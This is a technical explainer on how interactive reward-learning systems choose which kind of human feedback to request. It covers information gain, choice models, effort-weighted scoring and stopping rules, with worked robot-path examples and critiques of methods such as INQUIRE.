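# Choosing which type of feedback to request next in interactive reward learning

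## The four kinds of question a learner can ask

In interactive reward learning, a machine, most often a robot, asks a person for feedback on its behaviour. It uses the answers to learn a reward function, which scores behaviour by how well it matches what the person wants. The person can show the right behaviour, pick the better of two attempts, fix one of the machine's attempts, or say whether an attempt was acceptable. Some of these answers carry much more information than others, and some take the person much more work, so a system that accepts all four has to decide each time which one to ask for.

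### Why not write the reward by hand

Designers often write the reward function themselves, and often get it wrong. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi et al., 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning (training by trial and error against a reward) to self-driving cars. In 13 of them, the designers rewarded the outcomes they cared about and also behaviour they thought would lead to good driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane. Such hints easily backfire, since a penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably.

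The problem persists in newer systems, where a language model writes and revises the reward code. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared several such systems, and two of its authors rated the resulting behaviour. On a set of simulated humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained controllers earned more than 75 per cent of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters found all 9 unnatural. A scripted humanoid that hopped while facing backwards scored about as well as those controllers. In another task, a simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two raters is very few, but hopping backwards is clearly not walking.

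People don't have to state the whole reward rule when a system learns it from their answers. Someone who can't say what an extra second of travel time is worth can usually still tell which of two routes is better.

### Scoring a trajectory

A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, such as a robot arm's path from start to goal. Much of the work on choosing among feedback types assumes that the system can already measure a few features of any trajectory and lacks only the weight that the person puts on each. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the reward of a trajectory ξ as

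R(ξ) = w · Φ(ξ)

where Φ(ξ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory and w is the list of weights. To get the reward, multiply each feature by its weight and add up.

For example, a robot arm might carry a cup of coffee across a desk with a laptop on it. The reward depends on two features, the length of the path in metres and the number of seconds the cup spends above the laptop. A direct path is 1.0 metre long and passes over the laptop for 0.5 seconds, while a path around the laptop is 1.4 metres long. If the person's weights are −1 per metre and −2 per second, the direct path scores −2.0 and the path around scores −1.4, so the arm should go around. If the person doesn't mind the cup passing over the laptop, the weight per second is 0 and the direct path is better. Learning the reward here means finding out how much the person minds.

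Under this assumption, the system cannot learn that a person wants quiet if nobody has included a feature for noise, however many answers the person gives. A more flexible reward function would help, but Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that the updating described below becomes hard to compute when a reward function has many parameters, as a neural network does.

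### What each answer rules out

*INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022) compares the four feedback types. Its algorithm chooses both the type and the query, which is the specific request made to the person, such as to compare two given trajectories. The robot has to ask from its current starting point, so every trajectory in the table begins there.

| Feedback type | What the system shows | What the person may answer | Counts as better | Counts as worse |
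|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Only the starting point | Any trajectory from that point | The trajectory demonstrated | All the others |
| Comparison | Two trajectories | One of the two | The one picked | The one not picked |
| Correction | One trajectory | Any changed version of it | The changed version | The original |
| Binary label | One trajectory | Yes or no | Yes: the trajectory shown. No: all the others | Yes: all the others. No: the trajectory shown |

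The options open to the person make up the choice set. This set is explicit in a comparison, but in a demonstration it includes every trajectory the person could have shown, and nobody lists them all.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use a small grid world to show how much each type of answer narrows down the reward. A robot has to reach a goal on the far side of a rug, and the reward has three weights: one for staying off the rug, one for keeping it clean and one for reaching the goal. If the person compares a path across the rug with a path around it and picks the path around, that rules out every set of weights under which walking on the rug is good, which is half of the possibilities. It gives no information about the goal weight, because both paths end at the goal. A demonstration of the path around the rug rules out more. Some of the paths the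 person could have shown never reach the goal, so the demonstration rules out weights that make the goal bad. Others graze the rug, so it also rules out weights that make dirt good. A correction gives about as much information about the rug and the dirt as the demonstration, but none about the goal weight, because every corrected path still ends at the goal.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, express this as inequalities. If the person never errs, preferring one trajectory to another implies that w · (Φ(better) − Φ(worse)) is at least zero. A comparison or a correction supplies one such inequality, and a demonstration supplies one for each alternative the person passed over. With a budget of five answers of a single type in a small grid world, demonstrations left the smallest region of weights consistent with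 the answers. With unlimited answers of one type, comparisons did, because a comparison can rank any two trajectories, including two poor ones, while a demonstration only compares the best trajectory with others from the same start.

### Reading every answer as a choice

People make mistakes, so a system that eliminated weights after each answer could eliminate the right ones. Systems usually avoid this by keeping a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible reward functions, and updating it after each answer with Bayes' rule. The new probability of weights w is proportional to their old probability times the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer.

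This calls for a model of how people answer. The standard one makes the probability of picking an option c from a choice set C proportional to exp(β × reward):

P(c | w) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′)), summed over every c′ in C

The rationality coefficient β measures how reliably the person picks the higher-reward option. For someone whose weight on the laptop is −2, the skirting path has 0.6 more reward than the direct one. That person picks at random if β = 0, picks the skirting path 65 per cent of the time if β = 1, and picks it 95 per cent of the time if β = 5. As β grows without limit, the model approaches the hard inequalities above. Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form by assuming that the person settles for choices whose average reward is within some margin of the best. Of all the choice rules that fit this description, the exponential rule has the highest entropy,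 which means it assumes the least beyond the description itself. A wider margin means a lower β.

Jeon and colleagues' larger contribution is to show that nearly every kind of feedback fits this formula. To use it, a designer names the set of options the person was choosing from, then says which trajectory each option stands for, a step they call grounding. In a comparison, each option is already a trajectory. With an off switch, the options are to press the button or leave it alone, and pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stops and stays still. Once the designer has made both choices, the person's answer becomes evidence about reward like any other. Jeon and colleagues call the general idea reward-rational choice.

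Answers of different types can update one belief about the person's reward. If each answer depends only on that reward and not on earlier answers, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. Each type can have its own reliability parameter β, since people may answer some kinds of question less reliably. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same product rule and describes the problems that arise without it. Researchers who train a separate reward model for each type have to reconcile models with different scales and uncertainties, and those who combine the types in one training objective have to set the weight of each type by hand.

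Suppose the coffee example has a third path, a wide detour of 2.5 metres that also avoids the laptop, and no other paths are possible. The weight on length is fixed at −1 and β at 5, and the system initially considers laptop weights of 0, −2 and −4 equally likely. The rows show the belief after each answer in turn.

| Answer | Weight 0 | Weight −2 | Weight −4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 33% | 33% | 33% |
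| Comparison: skirting path picked over direct path | 6% | 46% | 48% |
| Binary label: "no" to the direct path | 1% | 47% | 52% |
| Demonstration: the skirting path | under 1% | 46% | 54% |
| Comparison: direct path picked over wide detour | under 1% | 91% | 9% |

A correction that changed the direct path into the skirting path would have had the same effect as the comparison in the second row, because both compare the same two trajectories.

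The formula's results depend on the choice set it is given, and designers define these sets differently. INQUIRE gives a "yes" to a trajectory the same probability as a demonstration of it, because both rank that trajectory above all the rest. This assumes more than a "yes" may mean, since the simulated teacher in INQUIRE's own tests said yes to any trajectory above a reward threshold. Jeon and colleagues instead read a "no" as a preference for whatever the person had expected the robot to do, based on studies in which people rewarded and punished relative to their expectations. They also treat a correction as a choice among all the pushes the person could have given the arm, with a smoothing rule that spreads the push along the rest of the path, whereas INQUIRE only compares the original path with the corrected one.

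Demonstrations also raise a practical difficulty. According to *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025), using the formula directly requires a very large, possibly infinite, set of options. The paper proposes treating feedback as orderings of trajectories instead. INQUIRE uses a sample of trajectories made of random actions, which keeps the sum finite but risks including few good trajectories.

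### Which type, then which query

At each turn, the system has a belief and a starting point, and it has to choose one of four feedback types and a query of that type. For a demonstration, there is only one possible request from a given starting point. For a correction or a binary label, the system has to pick a trajectory to show, and for a comparison it has to pick a pair. INQUIRE first finds the best query of each type, then compares the four using expected information gain, which is how much an answer should, on average, reduce the uncertainty in the belief.

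Many systems request only one type of feedback, and the coffee table example shows the drawback. After the demonstration, the system is almost sure that the person minds the laptop but cannot tell a weight of −2 from one of −4. Another demonstration from the same place would barely help, because a person with either weight would show the skirting path again. Under the model, a repeat shifts the probabilities of the two weights only from 46 and 54 per cent to 45 and 55. The comparison in the last row does separate the two weights, even though the person wants neither of the paths it offers.

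Fitzgerald and colleagues tested this situation with simulated teachers by keeping the robot at one starting point for 20 queries. Repeated demonstrations from that point were nearly identical and gave the system little information. INQUIRE learned better than any learner restricted to one type of feedback.

Bıyık and colleagues point out that the answer to a comparison of two trajectories carries at most 1 bit, the information in a fair coin toss, so a system that learns only from comparisons needs many of them if it begins with no idea of what the person wants. A system that learns only from demonstrations picks up the person's limits as a demonstrator. Bıyık cites evidence that people find it hard to steer robot arms with many joints, and that they want a self-driving car to drive more timidly than they do.

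A designer also can't rank the feedback types once and then choose queries at random. Larian and colleagues found that comparisons can in principle narrow down the reward weights further than any other type they studied. But when they drew queries at random in a grid world with lava, comparisons did worse than emergency stops, where the person halts the robot partway. Two random trajectories seldom differed in whether they touched lava, the feature that mattered most, while the stops came just as the robot was about to enter it.

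## Scoring different kinds of question on one scale

Answers of all four types update the same belief about the reward weights, so a system can score any query on one scale, its expected information gain. Statisticians use this score to choose between experiments, and *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) defines it in terms of experiments and their results. Here, the query is the experiment and the answer is its result.

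### From uncertainty to a score

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the belief gives probability b(w) to each candidate set of weights w, its entropy is

H(w) = −Σ b(w) · log₂ b(w), summed over every w

Entropy, measured in bits, is 0 when the system is certain, 1 when two candidates are equally likely and 2 when four are.

The expected information gain of a query q is the entropy now minus the entropy the system expects to be left with after the answer:

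EIG(q) = H(w) − Σ P(c) · H(w | c), summed over every answer c in the choice set

Here H(w | c) is the entropy of the belief after answer c. Because the answer isn't known in advance, the system weights each possible answer by P(c), its current probability. P(c) is the probability that a person with weights w would answer c, averaged over the current belief about w. A surprising answer can increase the entropy, but the average reduction in entropy over all possible answers is never negative.

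Used directly, this formula requires a new belief for every possible answer to every possible query. Bayes' rule gives an equivalent form that avoids the work:

EIG(q) = Σ b(w) · P(c | w) · log₂ [ P(c | w) / P(c) ], summed over every w and every c

The fraction is the factor by which answer c would multiply the probability of w. If an answer is equally likely under every candidate set of weights, the fraction is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the answer adds nothing to the score.

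Jeon and colleagues turn this into a rule for choosing the feedback type. Suppose the system can ask for n types of feedback, with choice sets C₁ to Cₙ. It works out the formula for each choice set and asks for the type with the largest result:

i* = the type i, from 1 to n, with the largest EIG(Cᵢ)

The probabilities P(c | w) come from the same exponential choice model that the system uses to interpret answers. The rule is greedy because it accounts for only the next answer. It also treats each type of feedback as a single choice set. This is true of demonstrations from a fixed starting point, but in comparisons every pair of trajectories is its own choice set, so in practice the system has to score individual queries as well as types.

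The number of possible answers limits the score. A comparison or a binary label has two possible answers, so it can provide at most 1 bit, while a demonstration picked from 1,000 possible trajectories could in principle provide almost 10 bits.

### Four paths across a room

Suppose a robot can cross a room by any of four parallel paths, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right. One is a person's favourite, and the person likes the others less the further they are from it. The robot assigns each path an equal probability of being the favourite, so its uncertainty is 2 bits. The person never makes a mistake.

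| Query | Possible answers, and the favourites that lead to each | Uncertainty left on average | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Each path: only that path | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Correction of path 2, by one path at most | Moved to 1: path 1. Left alone: path 2. Moved to 3: path 3 or 4 | 0.5 bits | 1.5 bits |
| Comparison of paths 2 and 3 | Picks 2: path 1 or 2. Picks 3: path 3 or 4 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
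| Binary label: "Is path 2 exactly the one you want?" | Yes: path 2. No: path 1, 3 or 4 | 1.19 bits | 0.81 bits |

The demonstration leaves no uncertainty about the path. The correction leaves none half the time and two equally likely paths, or 1 bit, the other half, so the average is 0.5 bits. The comparison always leaves two equally likely paths, or 1 bit. The binary label has a one in four chance of identifying the path. A "no" leaves three equally likely paths, or 1.58 bits, so the average is three quarters of 1.58, or 1.19 bits.

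The gain also depends on how the system uses each type. Asking for a correction to path 1 instead of path 2 is worth only 0.81 bits, because the person would move the robot to path 2 for three of the four favourites. If the person could move the robot as far as they liked, a correction would be worth 2 bits, the same as a demonstration. A lenient yes/no question can be worth more than a strict one. If "Would path 1 do?" gets a yes whenever the favourite is path 1 or its neighbour, yes and no are equally likely and the question is worth 1 bit.

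The ranking of query types also changes with the belief. In the four-path example, a demonstration is at first worth twice as much as a comparison, but once a comparison has left only paths 1 and 2, a well-chosen query of any type is worth the 1 bit that remains. In the image classification experiments of *Beyond Labels* (2026), the ratio between the gains of different query types stayed about the same from one answer to the next, so the system could use the ratios instead of re-estimating every gain. That shortcut is less suited to the four-path example, where the ratio falls from 2 to 1 after one answer.

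### Why informative questions tend to be easy to answer

So far the person has never been unsure. If the robot compares paths 1 and 3, though, and the favourite is path 2, both options are equally good and the person can only toss a coin. The gain falls from 1 bit to 0.70. The formula accounts for this without any extra term, as a third way of writing it makes clear:

EIG(q) = H(c) − Σ b(w) · H(c | w), summed over every w

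H(c) is the system's uncertainty about what the person will answer. H(c | w) is the uncertainty that would remain if the system had the person's weights, and it comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. A query scores well if the system can't predict the answer but the person could easily give it.

An older method, volume removal, ignores how hard a query is for the person to answer. It picks the query whose answer is expected to remove the most probability from the belief before the system rescales the belief to add up to one. For a comparison, the score is 1 − P(first option)² − P(second option)², which reaches its maximum of 0.5 whenever the system thinks both answers are equally likely, whether that is because it knows little about the person or because the person can't tell the options apart.

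Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, proved that volume removal gives its best score to an absurd query, one that shows the person the same trajectory twice. In their example, a robot is learning how fast to move, from 0 to 10 metres per second. Volume removal would split the range in half and might ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. They argue that the method had worked in earlier studies only because the search for the best query usually got stuck at a worse-scoring but more useful one.

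The four paths show the difference if the person now makes mistakes. Let a path's reward be minus its distance from the favourite, counted in paths, and let the rationality coefficient β be 1.

| Comparison | Volume removal score | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Path 2 with itself | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Path 2 with path 3 | 0.5 | 0.16 bits |
| Path 1 with path 4 | 0.5 | 0.44 bits |

When comparing paths 2 and 3, the person picks the one nearer the favourite 73 per cent of the time, whatever the favourite is. When comparing paths 1 and 4, they do so 73 per cent of the time if the favourite is an inner path, but 95 per cent if it is an outer one. Both comparisons were worth 1 bit when the person never made mistakes. Mistakes reduce the value of a demonstration even more, from 2 bits to 0.47, so it is now barely better than comparing paths 1 and 4.

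Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on four simulated tasks, with 100 randomly drawn reward functions. The system learned faster with information gain on every task, whether or not the simulated person could answer "about equal". That extra option helped volume removal, since identical trajectories no longer had the best score. The simulated people also gave fewer wrong answers to information gain queries than to volume removal queries, but only slightly fewer than to random queries, so much of the difference between the two methods comes from volume removal selecting unusually hard questions.

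Fifteen people then tested the methods in two simulated tasks, and 12 did so with a Fetch robot arm. Each person answered 15 queries from each method without knowing which was which. They rated the information gain queries easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they said significantly less often that they couldn't tell the options apart, and they preferred the behaviour the system had learned through information gain. The samples are small, but the results agree with the mathematics and the simulations.

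All of this concerns the choice among comparisons. For choosing among types of feedback, Jeon and colleagues proposed information gain, but their own experiment, with demonstrations and comparisons, used a form of volume removal. Because they assumed that answers contain no errors, comparing a trajectory with itself would have removed no volume, so that query could not have been chosen. However, they judged comparisons more harshly than demonstrations, scoring a comparison by the volume of possible rewards it would leave in the worst case and a demonstration by the volume it would leave on average.

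### How INQUIRE computes the score

Fitzgerald and colleagues describe INQUIRE as the first algorithm to choose among several feedback types by information gain. INQUIRE can't sum over every possible reward function and trajectory, so it estimates information gain from samples of both.

INQUIRE begins with M random sets of weights, each scaled to length 1, that represent the belief. At each turn, the robot starts in some state, and INQUIRE generates N trajectories from that state by taking random actions.

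Next, INQUIRE builds one table for all four feedback types. Each entry is exp(β · w · Φ(t)), the exponentiated reward of one trajectory t under one set of weights w. The table has a row and a column for every trajectory, so adding it to a copy with rows and columns swapped gives the sum for every pair of trajectories at once. INQUIRE then computes all the answer probabilities by addition and division.

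We can run the algorithm on a small example, using the four paths as the trajectories and four sets of weights, one for each possible favourite. If β is 1 and path 1 is the favourite, the entries for the four paths are 1, 0.37, 0.14 and 0.05.

| Feedback type | Probability of an answer | Example, if path 1 is the favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The entry for that trajectory, divided by the sum of all the entries | Shows path 1: 64% |
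| Comparison | The entry for that trajectory, divided by the sum of the two entries | Picks path 1 over path 4: 95% |
| Correction | The entry for the corrected trajectory, divided by the sum of that entry and the original's | Changes path 2 to path 1: 73% |
| Binary label | For "yes", the demonstration probability of the trajectory shown. For "no", the average demonstration probability of the others. INQUIRE then scales the two to add up to 100% | Says yes to path 1: 84% |

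The averaging in the last row matters when N is large. If "no" received the total probability of all the other trajectories, the model would predict "no" to almost every question, because even an excellent trajectory is only one of many.

The formula for expected information gain needs probabilities that add up to one over all the possible answers, but those in the correction row don't. In the published equation, INQUIRE compares each corrected trajectory with the original alone, so for the person in the example, the probabilities of the four possible results of correcting path 2 add up to 162 per cent. A correction's score is therefore not strictly on the same scale as the others. Callaghan, who also worked on INQUIRE, avoids this in a later learner, in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning* (2023), by treating a correction as a choice among all possible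 trajectories. The probabilities then add up to one, but the trajectory the robot shows no longer affects them, and a correction gets exactly the same score as a demonstration.

With the probabilities in hand, INQUIRE estimates the expected information gain of each query as

(1/M) · Σ P(c | w) · log₂ [ M · P(c | w) / Σ P(c | w′) ]

The outer sum covers every answer and every sampled set of weights, and the inner sum covers every sampled set w′. This is the earlier formula with each sample given a probability of 1/M. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) still uses the same estimate to choose comparisons.

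INQUIRE uses this score to pick the best query of each type and then the best of those four, after adjusting for the cost of each type if the designer has set one.

After each answer, INQUIRE refits the weights to all the answers so far. It restarts each of the M sets of weights from a random point and adjusts it step by step to make those answers more probable. Each step raises the weight on a feature if the chosen trajectory has more of it than the current weights predicted, and lowers the weight if the trajectory has less. The robot's best guess at the reward is the average of the M sets.

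INQUIRE deliberately stops the refit early. If every set of weights converged to the best fit, the sets would bunch together and the belief would look more certain than it should. Callaghan reports that the team used a loose stopping threshold to keep the samples spread out, and let the weights converge fully only when measuring how close they were to the truth. The spread of the samples, which the score treats as the robot's uncertainty, therefore depends partly on a setting the designers picked. Bıyık and colleagues instead use Metropolis-Hastings sampling, a standard method that aims to match the belief itself.

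### Where the estimate can go wrong

The fraction inside the logarithm can't exceed M, so no query can score more than log₂ M, which is about 6.6 bits with 100 sets of weights. A demonstration also can't score more than log₂ N, because the model allows only N answers. If the robot in the four-path example had sampled weights for only two of the favourites, it would score a demonstration at 1 bit, no better than a comparison. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of methods for choosing experiments, gives the same log₂ M limit for a family of estimates of this form and advises caution when the true gain is high or the sample small. Comparisons and binary labels never give more than 1 bit anyway, so with any reasonable sample the log₂ M limit affects only demonstrations and corrections. An underrated demonstration will often still score higher than a comparison, but it may lose once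 the designer counts the person's effort.

The random trajectories can also distort the scores. If a person would not want to show any of them, INQUIRE estimates the value of a demonstration as if the person had to pick the least bad one, and it has only poor trajectories to offer in a comparison. Fitzgerald and colleagues could not fully test for this weakness, because their simulated teacher also drew random trajectories and demonstrated the best one, a limit that a human teacher would not have.

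Callaghan's later work shows that changing only the set of trajectories can change which type of feedback scores best. In simulations of a lunar landing task, the learner mostly asked for demonstrations. In a study with people, it used a precomputed set of trajectories, chose a different mix of feedback types, and learned less well. When Callaghan reran the simulations with the precomputed set, the mix of types and the drop in learning both resembled those in the study.

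Jeon and colleagues built a better set of trajectories for their experiment. They computed the best trajectory under each candidate reward function, then added imperfect ones by putting noise into the calculation. This is practical in a 25 by 25 grid. It is harder for robot arms, because motion planners can't in general find the best trajectory. In a separate example with an arm, they used trajectories that were only locally optimal.

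INQUIRE sets β to 20 for every feedback type, a value Fitzgerald and colleagues chose by trial with simulated teachers who were always right. This weakens the preference for easy questions that information gain is supposed to provide. With β at 20, comparing paths 2 and 3 scores 1 bit, the same as comparing paths 1 and 4. If the person's true β is 1, the comparison of paths 2 and 3 is worth 0.16 bits. The update after the answer also uses a β of 20, so 27 per cent of the time the robot would nearly rule out the person's actual favourite. Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest a separate β for each type. The ranking of types can be sensitive to such details. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) includes a small example where changing a few settings of the environment changes whether a demonstration or a comparison is more informative.

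INQUIRE also can't switch to another starting state, even when a demonstration from there would be far more useful. This restriction also removes the advantage that Larian and colleagues found for comparisons, which depends on ranking trajectories from different starting states. INQUIRE may therefore score comparisons lower than a system that could show any two trajectories would. Jeon and colleagues let their learner choose among ten start-goal pairs in each grid. Fitzgerald and colleagues expect that letting INQUIRE choose the state would improve it too.

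Even a perfect estimate would measure the gain only relative to the robot's current belief, which can be confidently wrong. Merker and colleagues studied robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. People can't attend to everything while demonstrating, so someone might keep a mug of coffee upright and away from a laptop but overlook how close it passes to another person. The robot then infers that distance from people hardly matters, and its first comparisons go towards correcting that mistake.

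Merker and colleagues identify the neglected features and reset the belief about their weights to flat before asking any comparisons. Across 20 simulated set-ups, the average reward of the learned behaviour after five comparisons was 13 per cent higher with this correction than without it. A study with 12 people also found a clear improvement, although there the experimenters told the system which features had been neglected. The problem matters for any system that switches between types of question, because errors in the answers to one type affect the scores of the next.

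Finally, information gain rewards resolving any difference between sets of weights, including differences the system may not need to know. In the coffee example, laptop weights of −2 and −4 lead to the same path, yet a system that maximises information gain would still ask questions to tell them apart. Those questions are useful if the robot will later face desks where the two weights lead to different paths, but otherwise they waste the person's time. According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024), maximising information gain led to better learning than volume removal and other earlier methods on several measures, but it may be the wrong objective when the goal isn't certainty about the weights.

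## Putting the person's effort into the score

In the four-path example, a demonstration is worth 2 bits and a yes/no question 0.81, so a system that considers only information gain asks for the demonstration. But a demonstration may require steering a robot across a room with a joystick, while the yes/no question takes one word to answer. A designer can account for this by assigning each query a number for the time or effort the answer takes and combining it with the gain. Different ways of combining the two lead to different choices of query, even in this small example.

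### Three ways to combine gain and cost

The most direct rule divides the gain by the cost:

score(q) = EIG(q) / c(q)

Here c(q) is the cost of query q. If the cost is in seconds, the score is in bits per second.

A second rule subtracts the cost:

score(q) = EIG(q) − λ · c(q)

λ sets how many bits of information a query must provide for each unit of effort, so a high λ means that the person's time is valuable.

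Fitzgerald and colleagues use a third rule in INQUIRE, which divides the gain by the logarithm of the cost:

score(q) = EIG(q) / log c(q)

In their experiments, they set the person's effort at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a binary label. They give these numbers as an example and expect the right ones to differ between settings. Every query of a given type has the same effort value, so these values affect only the choice among types.

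The table applies all three rules to the four paths, using INQUIRE's costs and assuming the person never makes mistakes. The subtraction rule appears twice, with two values of λ.

| Feedback type | Gain in bits | Cost | Gain ÷ cost | Gain ÷ log cost | Gain − 0.05 × cost | Gain − 0.1 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Correction | 1.5 | 15 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0 |
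| Comparison | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Binary label | 0.81 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.31 |

The logarithmic rule picks the demonstration, as raw gain does. The plain ratio picks the binary label, and the other three types tie because the effort assumed for each happens to be proportional to its gain. Subtraction picks the demonstration if λ is below about 0.08 and the label if it is higher. Above 0.16, every score is negative, so no question is worth asking.

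The logarithmic rule favours the demonstration because it shrinks differences in effort. A demonstration takes four times as much effort as a label (20 versus 5), but the logarithm of 20 is only 1.9 times the logarithm of 5.

### The logarithm depends on the unit

INQUIRE's costs have no unit. If they were in seconds, a designer could instead count in blocks of four seconds, which would divide every cost by four. The person's effort would stay the same, but the logarithmic rule would select a different type of feedback.

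| Feedback type | Gain ÷ log cost, costs as published | Costs divided by 2 | Costs divided by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 0.67 | 0.87 | 1.24 |
| Correction | 0.55 | 0.74 | 1.13 |
| Comparison | 0.43 | 0.62 | 1.09 |
| Binary label | 0.50 | 0.89 | 3.64 |

Halving the costs is enough to give the label the higher score. Dividing them by four makes the logarithm of the demonstration's cost 7.2 times that of the label's, although the demonstration still takes only four times the effort. These figures are calculated from the published formula. INQUIRE's experiments used the same set of costs throughout, so they could not have revealed the problem.

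The formula divides by the logarithm of the person's effort, so its result depends on the unit used to measure effort. If the effort is exactly 1, the logarithm is 0 and the formula divides by zero. If it is below 1, the logarithm is negative, and between two types that take the same effort the rule would prefer the one with less to gain. Counting effort in thousandths of the original unit makes the logarithms nearly equal (9.9 for the demonstration and 8.5 for the label), so the rule almost ignores effort.

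The other two rules don't have this problem. Dividing every effort value by four multiplies every ratio by four, so the ranking doesn't change. Under subtraction, the scores stay exactly the same if the designer also multiplies λ by four. To reduce differences in effort, as the logarithm does, a designer can divide by the square root of the effort instead. A demonstration then counts as twice the effort of a label in any unit, and in the four-path example this rule picks the demonstration every time.

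In simulation with the published costs, INQUIRE requested more binary labels than it did when it ignored cost. It did so at the start of one task, in the middle of another, and at scattered points throughout the lunar landing task. Averaged over each task, it got closer to the true reward weights for the effort spent than learners restricted to one feedback type, or than a learner that always requested three demonstrations and then comparisons. However, Fitzgerald and colleagues used the same assumed costs to choose the queries and to add up the effort afterwards, so the result shows that INQUIRE economises well under those costs, but not whether a person would have found the session easier.

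### Effort over a whole session

The plain ratio is the better guide if the robot can keep asking questions. Suppose it asks about one path at a time until it has found the favourite. It finds the favourite with the first question a quarter of the time and with the second another quarter. Otherwise it needs only a third question, because two paths are left and either answer identifies the favourite. The robot asks 2.25 questions on average, which takes an effort of 11.25. The demonstration provides the same 2 bits for an effort of 20.

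If the person has patience for only one question, the demonstration is clearly better. The ratio suits a robot that can ask many questions within a fixed limit on the person's total effort. Subtraction suits a robot that has no such limit and must judge whether each further question is worth the effort.

The ratio can also mislead if the effort estimates leave out the time between queries, when the person may have to read new instructions or wait while the robot works out its next query. This happens once with a demonstration and 2.25 times on average with the yes/no questions. If it adds 7 units of effort each time, the two approaches take the same total effort, and above 7 the demonstration takes less. A designer who uses the ratio should therefore include this fixed overhead in the effort for every query. Otherwise, the robot will tend to ask many small questions.

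### When to stop asking

Neither form of division tells the robot when to stop, because any question with some gain has a positive score. Subtraction does. Bıyık and colleagues introduced a stopping rule of this kind along with their method for choosing easy comparisons. They express the cost directly in bits, so that λ disappears, and stop when

max over q of [ EIG(q) − c(q) ] < 0

The robot finds the question with the best balance of gain and cost, and the session ends if that question's cost exceeds its gain. They suggest that c(q) might include the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, and how easy the question is to interpret. They wrote the rule for comparisons, but a designer could use the same formula to take the maximum over all four feedback types, each with its own cost.

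The proof relies on overlap between the information that different questions provide. On average, a question gives no more information later than it would now, because the answers in between will have supplied some of the same information. If the best question now loses 0.1 bits after subtracting the person's effort, ten more questions will lose at least 1 bit in total on average. If the best question now has a net gain, stopping would forgo that gain.

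This reasoning covers a list of questions whose length is fixed in advance, and a robot that can stop early is in a slightly different position. Suppose that, in the example of the four paths, the robot can ask only the strict yes/no questions, and the person's effort counts as 0.85 bits per question. The first question is worth 0.81 bits, so under the rule the robot stops at once. If it instead continues until it finds the favourite, it gains 2 bits for an average effort of 2.25 × 0.85, or 1.91 bits, and comes out 0.09 bits ahead. This happens because a "no" raises the value of the next question from 0.81 to 0.92 bits, while a "yes" lets the robot stop. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing a different guarantee, that information gain lacks adaptive submodularity, the property that would rule out such cases. In this example the rule is wrong only if the effort per question is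 between 0.81 and 0.89 bits, so it is still sensible, though not exactly optimal.

Bıyık and colleagues tested the rule with simulated people in four environments: an abstract control problem, a driving simulator, a robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a robot arm. The cost they used favours comparisons whose two options differ mainly in one respect:

c(q) = ε − (largest feature difference) + (second-largest feature difference)

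In the coffee example, the direct path and the path around the laptop differ by 0.4 metres and 0.5 seconds, so comparing them costs ε − 0.1. The path around the laptop and the wide detour differ by 1.1 metres and in nothing else, so that comparison costs ε − 1.1. A person answering the second question only has to think about length. (The experiments put the features on a common scale first, which metres and seconds are not.)

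The constant ε decides how soon the robot stops. To set it, Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 people and recorded the value of ε that would have ended each session just as the estimated weights stopped getting closer to the true ones. They then tested the average of these values on 100 new simulated people. In all four environments, the rule ended most sessions close to the point where total gain minus total cost was highest. A second test, in which every question had the same cost, gave similar results.

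That is good evidence that the rule finds the best stopping point for a given cost, but weaker evidence about how to set the cost. The calibration used the simulated people's true weights, which a designer working with real people doesn't have, and the test included no real people.

Gain in bits may also be the wrong measure to set against effort, since a system that is unsure of the weights may already behave well, as the coffee example showed. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues compared two ways of deciding that a learner has had enough feedback. One stops when the entropy of the belief has fallen far enough. The other samples reward functions from the belief and calculates how much reward the robot's current behaviour would lose under each, on a scale where random behaviour loses 1. It stops when the loss is very probably below a chosen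 limit.

They tried both in a simulated grid world with demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. The test based on lost reward was more accurate for all four types, because the robot often behaved well long before its belief had narrowed. With emergency stops, though, every test scored 0.07 or less on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect. The learner did not choose its feedback and faced no penalty for queries, so these experiments do not directly test the rule above. The results do suggest that a robot that counts only bits of information would tend to keep asking for too long.

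### Measuring effort in people

All of these rules need values for the effort of giving feedback, and INQUIRE's values are assumptions. Researchers have measured this effort mainly by timing answers, using questionnaires about mental workload (as in a 30-person robot-arm study described later), and asking people to rate how easy a question or a whole session was.

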